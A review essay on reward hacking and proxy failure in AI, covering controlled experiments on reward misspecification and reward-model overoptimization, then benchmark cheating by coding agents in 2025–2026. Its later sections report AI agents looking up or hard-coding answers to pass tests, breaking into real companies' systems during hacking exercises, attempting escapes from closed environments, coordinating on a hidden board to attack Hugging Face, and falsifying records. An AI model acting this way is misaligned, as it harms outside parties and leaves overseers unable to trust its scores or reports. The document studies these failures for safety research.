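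The distinction is sound, but today's language models are not clearly on the machine side of it. When Ozer and Nti told coding agents that the written specification took priority over the tests, the agents stopped cheating altogether. The child would respond in roughly the same way, and the result suggests that the models could work out what was wanted once someone made the priority clear. The training process that produces such a model is closer to Ullman and Bridgers' machine, since it reinforces whatever scores well and cannot infer what was intended.

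In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish *closed* proxy failure, in which optimization itself makes the proxy worse, from *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor for some other reason. The growing gap for conventional cars was largely closed, because carmakers prepared their cars for the test. The official figures for plug-in hybrids were wrong partly because drivers charged their cars less than the formula assumed, which is closer to an open failure. Only closed failures are direct evidence that harm grows with optimization intensity, so a list that mixes the two will exaggerate how often this happens.

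The single-mechanism claim is probably right at the very general level at which John and colleagues make it, which has to cover rat catchers, dopamine and peacocks' tails. Steel's method of extrapolation requires comparing systems close to the point of harm, where it matters whether the agent understands the goal and what stops it from acting on a loophole. Two systems can share the pressure that John and colleagues describe even if something restrains it in one and nothing does in the other.

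Their account also gives little guidance on search power. They cite writers who think that higher stakes increase the pressure, but they treat it as given that a system will find loopholes sooner or later, even if it explores at random. A system with greater search power should find them sooner. Researchers can measure how much sooner, and with how much harm, only by making an optimizer stronger while keeping its proxy the same.

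## Controlled experiments that made the optimizer stronger

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first systematic test of what happens when an optimizer gets stronger and its proxy stays the same. With five of the nine faulty proxies tested, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Later experiments on language models gave more mixed results, partly because making a model more capable is not the same as optimizing it harder for its proxy.

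### Nine faulty proxies

The agents were neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting to earn more of it. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Pan and colleagues used four simulations, in which an agent drove a few cars among simulated human drivers, set the level of COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

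For each simulation, the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one proxy for it. Some proxies included the right considerations but gave one the wrong weight. Others replaced one consideration with another, such as using average speed instead of commute time. One measured speed on only part of the road. The researchers trained the agents on the proxy alone, then scored them on the true reward.

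| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
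| Atari | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The table shows what happened as the researchers made the networks larger, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also varied three other kinds of capability, in one simulation each:

- Training time: with the Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy.
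- Fineness of action: when the agent could control a car's acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly level.
- Quality of observation: when more COVID testing gave the agent better information, the true reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

Agents given finer control or better information found different ways to earn about the same proxy score. This is worrying for anyone who monitors a system by its proxy, because the change in behavior did not show up in the score.

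Checking beforehand whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where harm occurred, even among the actions of the fully trained agent. Of the proxies the researchers checked, only average speed was negatively correlated with its true reward.

The researchers chose the proxies, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often faulty proxies do harm. Two of the five also depend on a debatable choice of true reward, though the traffic results are harder to dispute. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and did more to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions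 earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored lower on the true reward because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill.

### The car that stopped merging

In one traffic simulation, cars from a slip road had to join a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their car on the slip road and leave it there. This left the people in it stuck but raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down and greatly outnumbered those waiting to join.

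An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise while the average trip gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are on a kilometre of highway and one car wants to join them. If it merges, the 20 cars drive at 60 km/h and the merging car averages 40. The average speed is then 59 km/h, and the average trip takes 61 seconds. If the car stops for ten minutes instead, the others can drive at 72 km/h. Counting the stopped car's speed as zero, the average speed rises to 69 km/h, but the average trip takes 76 seconds.

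Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, a capability threshold at which an agent switches to a different strategy and the true reward drops sharply. Networks of every size could brake, and a traffic engineer might well have foreseen this strategy. The experiment therefore shows more powerful search within a known set of actions, a milder problem than the unforeseen actions that worried Carlier and Davidson.

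Even so, a developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning, because those networks merged and extrapolating from their results would have predicted more merging. Pan and colleagues therefore concluded that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to ensure safety. They suggested looking for policies that behave unlike a smaller, trusted one, but each detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

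More capable agents did not always do worse on the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, a "pacifist" proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players earn partly by destroying enemies. Larger networks still did better on both measures because both rewarded good flying. They survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. The four-hour target in English A&E departments worked in a similar way.

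Some agents exploited even this benign proxy by using a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, which earned them a high pacifist reward for doing nothing.

### Optimizing against a learned reward model

The proxies in these simulations were hand-written formulas. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. They then optimize the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement.

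*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimization continues. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as the proxies.

They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to gradually change the language model itself.

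The researchers measured how far optimization had gone by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimized policy and the starting policy. This is the average, over the answers the optimized policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a policy used only a tenth of its original answers, each ten times as likely as before, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

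Gao and colleagues define the distance *d* as the square root of this divergence. If *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, these two curves fit their results:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *α* determines how quickly the score rises at first, and *β* determines how soon the gains run out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are not estimates from the experiment.

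| Answers sampled (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in gold score (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, sampling ten answers brings most of the gain in gold score, and sampling 147 brings all of it. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, and by 24 million answers the whole gain is gone. The decline takes so many answers because distance grows very slowly with *n*. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

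The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *β*, so their gains lasted longer. In the example, halving *β* would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the gold scores and the errors both followed a bell curve, picking answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the rise in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's list, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

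The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, its highest-scoring answer was a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any harm that neither model penalizes.

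### What later work adds to the curves

The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model judging quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the early gains grow roughly with *d*. They treat the task as choosing the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of *K* and ln *M*. Once *K* passes ln *M*, the data can't support further gains, and optimizing more risks over-optimization.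 On this account, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, roughly doubles the amount of optimization worth doing and raises the best achievable gain by about 40%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, whose count is the usual measure of its size), and the results closely matched the predicted dependence on data. However, every experiment used the same starting policy, so the results help developers plan for optimization pressure but give no information about more capable policies.

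Improving the proxy helps with some failures more than others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to check each answer against a list of criteria. When the checker started giving credit for a criterion, they recorded whether three stronger models all rejected that credit. On medical questions, the share rejected by all three rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

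The strong checker could still enforce only what was on the list. About 90% of the list's weight went to including things, such as facts and disclaimers, and very little went to avoiding errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer medical answers that covered more and contained more mistakes. The three stronger models preferred its answer on 86% of questions when they judged using the list, but preferred the original model's answer on 78% when they judged without it.

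### More pressure or a more capable policy?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a larger policy over-optimizes sooner, by comparing language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The researchers found this surprising, and got similar results with a much larger reward model.

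If this holds generally, what matters is how far optimizing for the proxy has moved a policy, not how capable the policy was at the start. Measuring by distance doesn't fully explain the result, because the larger policy moved less far in the same number of training steps. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

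The result is consistent with the traffic experiment, because Pan and colleagues counted both network size and training time as "optimization power" and did not compare large and small networks at an equal distance from a common starting point. Larger networks also usually reached higher proxy scores. They may have done more harm because they were better at finding strategies, or only because they got closer to the proxy's maximum.

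Newer experiments with several policy sizes have produced conflicting results. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose findings support Gao's, repeated the medical training with the weak checker and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of undeserved new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, while the larger policies wrote better answers throughout.

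*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the effect of policy size depends on the proxy. The policies wrote stories, and another model judged which of two was better. Larger policies reached higher gold scores when the judge gave only a verdict. When the judge reasoned first, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) reached the highest peak, but its score began to decline earliest, at around training step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed set of stories, so their accuracy there was a poor guide to how well they would withstand optimization.

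This limits Gao's result but doesn't overturn it, because Raychev and colleagues compared policies by training step, and the largest policy may have moved further from its starting point with each step. But a larger policy could still go wrong sooner for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps.

The clearest evidence that capability matters comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They gave models of three sizes the same amount of training on programming problems with the same flawed tests. By the end, the model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its attempts, the one with 7 billion in 48% and the one with 14 billion in 65%. They call this pattern "threshold-like", though three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but smooth rise.

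In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for capability. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that used several features together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so their gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller. Part of this gap is probably due to incompetence, since a weak programmer can pass simple tests honestly and still fail harder ones. When the same agents searched for longer, the gap did not close and often widened.

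Two other studies suggest that how heavily a model is trained on reward matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports substantially more cheating in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that had less reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in simple text-based worlds, training on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety score. This happened at every model size tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

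*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier studies of how various risks change with model size. For reward hacking, some studies found that larger models were worse, some found that they were better, and some found little difference. Most comparisons in the review covered only two to five sizes within one model family.

The skill needed to exploit the proxy may explain these results. The weak medical checker gave credit for answers that met half of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic, which a model of any size can produce. Cheating on the programming tests required code that exploited how the tests ran, which the smallest model may not have been able to write. If so, capability matters until a model can exploit the flaw, and pressure matters after that. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

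A capable model also has less need to cheat when it can do the task honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes training runs in which models started cheating, stopped and later started again. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating, while the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, both models returned to cheating sooner. Colombian officers may have faced a similar choice between cheating and doing the task honestly as guerrillas became harder to reach.

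Greater capability can therefore increase or reduce the harm, depending on whether it improves the model's ability to exploit the proxy more than its ability to do the intended task. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### Smooth curves and sudden switches

Gao's smooth curves resemble the statistical evidence on human institutions. In the simplified model of the Colombian army, faked results rise steadily with the reward, and English hospitals suspended more patients from waiting lists as the pressure grew. In all three cases, the same agents push harder using methods they already have, and researchers can estimate the effect of each extra unit of pressure. Unlike Gao's gold scores, which eventually fell, hospital death rates did not clearly worsen at any level of pressure.

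A smooth average can hide sudden changes. The gold score for the question about the sponge jumped up and down as the number of answers grew, and only the average over many questions followed a smooth curve. Roth and colleagues let agents play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. Agents often needed several games to discover a planted way to cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. These agents switched abruptly but at different times, so their average rate of cheating would rise gradually. The Colombian figures are also averages, over hundreds of municipalities, so we can't tell from them whether individual brigades turned to murder gradually or suddenly.

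Extrapolating from a smooth curve can go wrong even without a phase transition. Canale considers the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as models grow. He proves that if this effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, fits on small models underestimate its later growth. Suppose the effort is 10√*N* + 0.01*N*^1.5 for a model of size *N*. It rises from about 10 to 110 as *N* goes from 1 to 100. A power law through those two points predicts about 1,200 at *N* = 10,000, but the true figure is 11,000 because the second term, which is small in the smaller models, grows faster than the first.

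Sudden switches in AI experiments resemble individual scandals and loopholes more than they resemble statistical studies. Volkswagen's defeat device was a new strategy rather than a slight extension of an old one. Plug-in hybrids also made the problem suddenly larger, because their gap was several times that of other cars. These cases show that an optimizer can switch to a much more harmful strategy, but not how much extra pressure or skill the switch takes, because nobody observed a series of otherwise similar companies on both sides of the threshold.

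Experiments can provide that series, and sometimes an early warning of cheating. During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly asked their models whether a given program was correct, whether weak tests would accept it, and how it could pass them without solving the problem. The models became good at answering all three questions roughly 40 training steps before cheating became common. Among versions that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that answered well were cheating in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Investigators of human scandals rarely have such early measurements, because they usually arrive after the cheating has begun and have to reconstruct what people knew beforehand.

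## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: gaming tests and acting outside them

Most of the models in those experiments were small. Researchers can now also study much stronger ones, because AI companies and outside testers run them through thousands of tasks and record every step. On one prominent programming test, the share of passes that models got by cheating rose sharply in newer models, then fell sharply in the newest ones. In 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests went outside the tests and broke into real organizations' systems.

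### Judging whether an agent earned its pass

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task, to find out how many passes were *unearned*, meaning that the agent got credit without showing the skill the task was supposed to measure. The runs fell into 29 groups, each covering one model on one *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks.

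An automatic scan checked each record for warning signs, such as contact with outside websites. A language model then read the record and gave a verdict, a second model challenged the verdict, and another model settled any disagreement. The models could call an unearned pass a *violation* only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific way around the test and had affected the grade or tried to.

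For example, one task revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a constant that happened to produce an answer beginning with those characters, which counted as a violation. Another agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in the wrong file. The grader should have rejected the work, but nothing suggested the agent was trying to cheat.

Two of the researchers checked the method by labelling 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This is encouraging for clear cases, but it doesn't show how well the method handles harder ones, such as the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

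### A steep rise, then a steep fall

The biggest changes were on SWEBench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. An agent gets a copy of a project from before some change and has to make the change itself. Many copies still contained the project's later history, including the solution written by human programmers, which the agent could look up.

| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Earned passes | Violation rate on matched tasks |
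|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 44 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 13 | 73% (60–84%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 32 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 73 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 31 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 92 | 0% (0–4%) |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models, and each company's models are listed from oldest to newest. The violation rates cover only tasks that the company's other models had also passed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The earned passes cover every task in the sample and are calculated from the counts that Luo and colleagues report.

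Opus 4.7 had three tries at each task and the other models had one. A task counted as a violation if any passing try broke the rules, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to register a violation, and the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 was probably larger than the table shows. The increase looks like one of the phase transitions in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but three models per company, all trained differently, are too few to locate a threshold.

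Fable 5.1 cheated on 11% of the 36 tasks it passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of those same tasks, or 67%. The later fall is therefore nearly as large when both models are compared on the same tasks. This suggests it is not just a side effect of counting only passes, which excludes a task if a model stops cheating on it and then fails.

Fable 5.1 passed 36 tasks, 32 of them honestly, whereas Fable 5 passed 52, only 13 of them honestly. Fable 5 might have solved some of the other tasks if it hadn't looked up the answers, so 13 understates what it could do. Still, the pass rate fell while the programming ability it was meant to measure apparently improved. A company that chose between the models by pass rate would have picked Fable 5 despite its cheating.

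Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better *alignment*, which means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. They used existing runs and did not equalize the settings, so some groups of agents may have been able to reach the internet or a project's history while others could not. Most of the fall was in one kind of violation, looking up solutions in project histories, which the judges recorded 84 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and once for GPT-6 Astra across all five benchmarks. The counts would be the same whether a model had learned not to look there or had looked and found nothing.

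### Closing one route to the answer

The newer models in the rising phase also cheated on tasks that older models had passed without cheating. Benchmark weaknesses that had seemed harmless became a problem once agents could find and use them. Among the tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Luo and colleagues found one on which only Opus 4.7 cheated and 25 on which only Fable 5 did. For GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were one and 70.

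These counts, however, are of tasks rather than kinds of cheating. The violations were concentrated in a few familiar kinds, mainly obtaining a solution the agent wasn't supposed to have access to. When newer models found new openings, the researchers could mostly fit them into existing categories. More capable agents seem to have used known tricks in more places, which can raise the rate of cheating as much as inventing new ones.

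Luo and colleagues also tried to repair three tasks. An early repair to one of them removed the solution from the project's history. The recorded cheat no longer worked when the researchers replayed it, so the repair looked successful. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the agent's environment, and one in seven fresh attempts at the task found it. After the researchers removed that copy, no attempt reached the protected material.

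In another task, agents had to reconstruct the technical description of an industrial robot. Three models passed by downloading an existing description from different places on the internet. The researchers then cut off internet access, because blocking those addresses one by one would have left others open. Each model had three more tries, and only one of the nine attempts produced an honest pass. The original passes were almost no evidence of whether the models could do the work.

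A repair therefore has to address the information itself, not just the route one agent used to get it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even the final repairs have withstood only a small number of attempts by particular models. An agent that searches longer or differently may find another copy of the information.

### Why studies disagree about the trend

A model's cheating rate can vary widely between benchmarks. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% on HCAST, a broader suite. Luo and colleagues, who cite these figures, mention that o3 could see how its work would be scored on RE-Bench, which may explain part of the difference. In their own data, Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the matched SWEBench Pro tasks and on none of the 295 matched tasks in MCP Atlas, a benchmark of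 skill with software tools. Differences this large between benchmarks can easily hide a trend between models or create the appearance of one.

The size of the rise also depends on how cheating is defined. GPT-5.1 Codex had a violation rate of 2% on SWEBench Pro, but another 28% of its passes were unearned without clear evidence of intent. If we count all unearned passes, OpenAI's rate went from 30% to 70% to 4%. It still rose and then fell, but it slightly more than doubled instead of increasing thirtyfold.

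More capable agents can seem to cheat less, as they did in SpecBench, where Zhao and colleagues counted any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That definition covers deliberate cheating, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized answers, but it also covers failures that come only from lack of ability. Luo's definition excludes those failures by requiring evidence of intent.

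Even by Zhao and colleagues' measure, stronger AI models may not bring smaller gaps in practice, because people give them bigger jobs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but a developer who switches to a better model and a much larger project at the same time could easily end up with a wider gap.

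*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests the effect of difficulty more cleanly by offering 13 models the same shortcuts on a standard and a harder version of each task. Honest solutions took a median of 12 actions on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% on the standard tasks to 19.6% on the harder ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. The second increase is too small to be reliable by itself, but all 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. A model's low cheating rate on tasks it finds easy is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave on harder ones.

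Agents sometimes cheat on tasks that cannot be done honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 programming problems, nine of which had faulty tests, such as tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers directly into its program on four of the nine faulty problems, but on only one of the other 145. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) cites another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which models exploited impossible tasks up to 76% of the time and stronger models generally cheated more.

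This helps explain why SpecBench and ImpossibleBench got opposite results. A more capable model has less need to cheat on a task it can do honestly, but on an impossible task its extra ability can only help it cheat or recognize that it should stop.

Training can also reverse the trend. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, heavier reinforcement learning was linked to more cheating at all four companies tested, including DeepSeek. Anthropic's rate rose from 0.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gabor and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated unusually often and that Anthropic's later reasoning models cheated less, but they found no significant trend over time across all the companies.

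Anthropic's rates may therefore have risen and fallen once before they rose and fell again on SWEBench Pro. These results come from different benchmarks, so they don't form a single series. But the sequence would make sense if developers train away the cheating they can see and it returns when stronger models are given harder tasks. Europe's emissions gap grew again in the same way after a better test had narrowed it. Gabor and colleagues similarly note that their problems stayed the same while models improved, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

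### Claude models in real companies' systems

In all these benchmarks, a cheating agent spoils a measurement but usually harms nobody. In July 2026, however, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth, which the first search had missed.

All four happened during exercises, built by an outside company, in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret called a *flag*. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

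- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted a record.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model attacked outside systems after wrongly concluding that it was inside a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realized that its target was real.
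- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into somebody else's system.

Anthropic had first described these as operational failures because the models kept saying that everything was simulated. The later assessment put more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context.

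The researchers also replayed parts of the records with edited evidence to see what would have stopped the models. Mythos 5 continued until the evidence clearly showed that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In the replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the target system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those actions were only reading. An explicit instruction in the prompt stopped it completely. Similarly, Ozer and Nti found that a single sentence about priorities ended cheating in their coding tasks.

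Anthropic then built simulations of such situations and tested eight models in them. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area, and how often it tried to escape a closed environment during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
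| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column has a peak similar to the one on SWEBench Pro, at about the same point in the series of models. Anthropic put every model in the same scenarios here, so this is some evidence that the later fall in cheating came partly from a real change in its models. The evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues tested Fable models, not Mythos ones. The second column shows high rates among the older models and a fairly general decline, interrupted by Mythos 5.

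The exact rates deserve little weight because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models did serious harm only when they had concluded, correctly, that some or all of the situation was fake. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that harm simply rises with capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models in its replays, yet it was less harmful than Mythos 5 in both scenarios.

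Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspects that cheating learned in flawed training tasks is the main reason some models push past boundaries more than others. In a simulated attack simple enough to test willingness more than skill, none of the eight models took part, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. If Anthropic is right, gaming a benchmark and breaking into a stranger's computer are related problems.

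### The attack on Hugging Face

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up and used a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

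The trouble began with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them found one another while looking for a way to cheat.

The agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, which took them four hours according to a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked.

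OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The extra harm did not improve their scores, and somebody watching only the scores would not have noticed it. Controlled experiments had already shown agents behaving worse while their proxy scores stayed level, but on a far smaller scale.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the agents already active on the board took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. About 7% of the agents whose records METR studied also falsified parts of those records. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

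This case offers a little evidence about the effects of search power, which is rare. OpenAI reports that the agents responsible used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Reasoning time is close to the "dose" of search power, which human-run programmes cannot vary. But the comparison was uncontrolled. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep going, so the longest runs would have included more of the hardest cases anyway. Training also contributed. During a training run that fed into the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common, and the training process rewarded them.

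METR's account is weakened by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which investigators used to read most of the records because they were so long. About 5% of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

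OpenAI concluded that one cause was the lack of a safe way to give up. Gomez tested a simple way to do so, a tool for reporting broken tests, on the nine faulty problems from EvilGenie, using eight models that had cheated often enough for an improvement to be measurable. With no intervention, they cheated in 23.6% of attempts. The tool cut this to 15%, a written rule against cheating cut it to 9.7%, and the two together cut it to 5.3%, without reducing the number of problems solved. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. A reporting tool might have helped at OpenAI, though agents that had already joined a large group effort to cheat may be harder to divert than one agent with one faulty test. The tool would also have to work. When Opus 4.6 tried to quit, the command it used failed.

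### Known tricks in unexpected places

The testers misjudged what their agents could do. Anthropic's main mistake was believing that the exercises had no internet connection. The company had also never tried an exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. OpenAI had tested its closed environment beforehand, but it did not foresee that agents could communicate through a shared software service or that they would combine several unknown flaws to reach the internet.

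Knowing which actions an agent could take would not always have been enough to predict what it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the agent took a series of unauthorized actions online. The testers knew that it could act on the internet but failed to predict how it would use that ability.

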